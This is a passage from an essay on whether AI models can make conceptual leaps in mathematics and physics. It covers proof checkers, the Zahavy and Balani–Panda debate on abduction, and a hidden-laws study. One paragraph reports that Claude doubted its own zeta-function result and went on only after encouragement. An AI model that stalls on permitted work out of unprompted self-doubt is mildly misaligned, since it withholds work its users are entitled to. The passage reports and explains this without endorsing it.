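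Results without a formal proof have been less reliable. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

A checker also helps a model that doubts its own results. When Claude obtained a result on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, it was sceptical and continued only after some encouragement. Anthropic thinks Claude may have been sceptical because it had learned from its training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. The researchers who counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells were in much the same position and gave up. A formal proof would have settled the matter for them, but biology has no equivalent.

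### Is refuting a hypothesis a conceptual leap?

The AI researcher Tom Zahavy argued in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026) that language models can generalise from examples and are getting better at deduction, but can't make the kind of leap that led Einstein to general relativity. Philosophers call this leap abduction, which means guessing a new rule that would explain a puzzling fact. According to Zahavy, Einstein made the leap by imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel, and a model that has only read about falling has nothing comparable to draw on.

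Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that models can't make the leap but give a different reason. Their example is Max Planck, who didn't need to imagine a bodily experience to propose in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size hν. In their account, classical physics predicted that a hot body gives off infinite energy, and Planck could not let that prediction stand. They argue that a language model can, because being wrong has no physical consequences for it.

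I doubt that Planck's case supports this. He found his formula by fitting new measurements of the light from hot bodies, and only afterwards looked for a theory to explain it. The infinite energy became a famous problem later. Balani and Panda quote him as saying that "a theoretical interpretation had to be found at any cost", which fits someone who already had a working formula. They also cite a finding that models' outputs became hardly more random as the problems got harder, while accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This fits Zhang's finding that models overlook their own errors. But a model that fails to notice an error may still be able to drop the rule that caused it, and a proof checker such as Lean will reject an argument with a false step whether or not the model suffers for it.

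Zahavy's claim holds up better against the mathematical results. The models that refuted the hypotheses did not change what counts as an algorithm or a proof, and somebody else had already written down the assumption, named it and explained why it was worth attacking. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts the ideas in OpenAI's October proofs into new and old. It identifies a new way of bounding the matrix exponent in the proofs, built largely on existing tools, including a theory of Strassen's. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of AI discoveries in physics by type, but has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks.

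Reusing old tools doesn't disqualify a discovery, though. Einstein took the geometry of curved space from nineteenth-century mathematicians, but he worked out which assumption to give up. Nobody asked the models in October to do that. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports that several models can abandon their usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out, but there too the researchers supplied the conditions.

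The hidden-laws study comes closest to testing this, since nobody told the models that anything was wrong. GPT-6-Astra still found the altered law in 7 of 42 runs. These were small changes in a simple simulated room, very far from general relativity, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are incapable of such a step. It seems more likely that the best current model does this badly and the others hardly do it at all.

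Hassabis's test would be better evidence if anyone could run it with a strong enough model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion words and word pieces of old text, which they expect to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.
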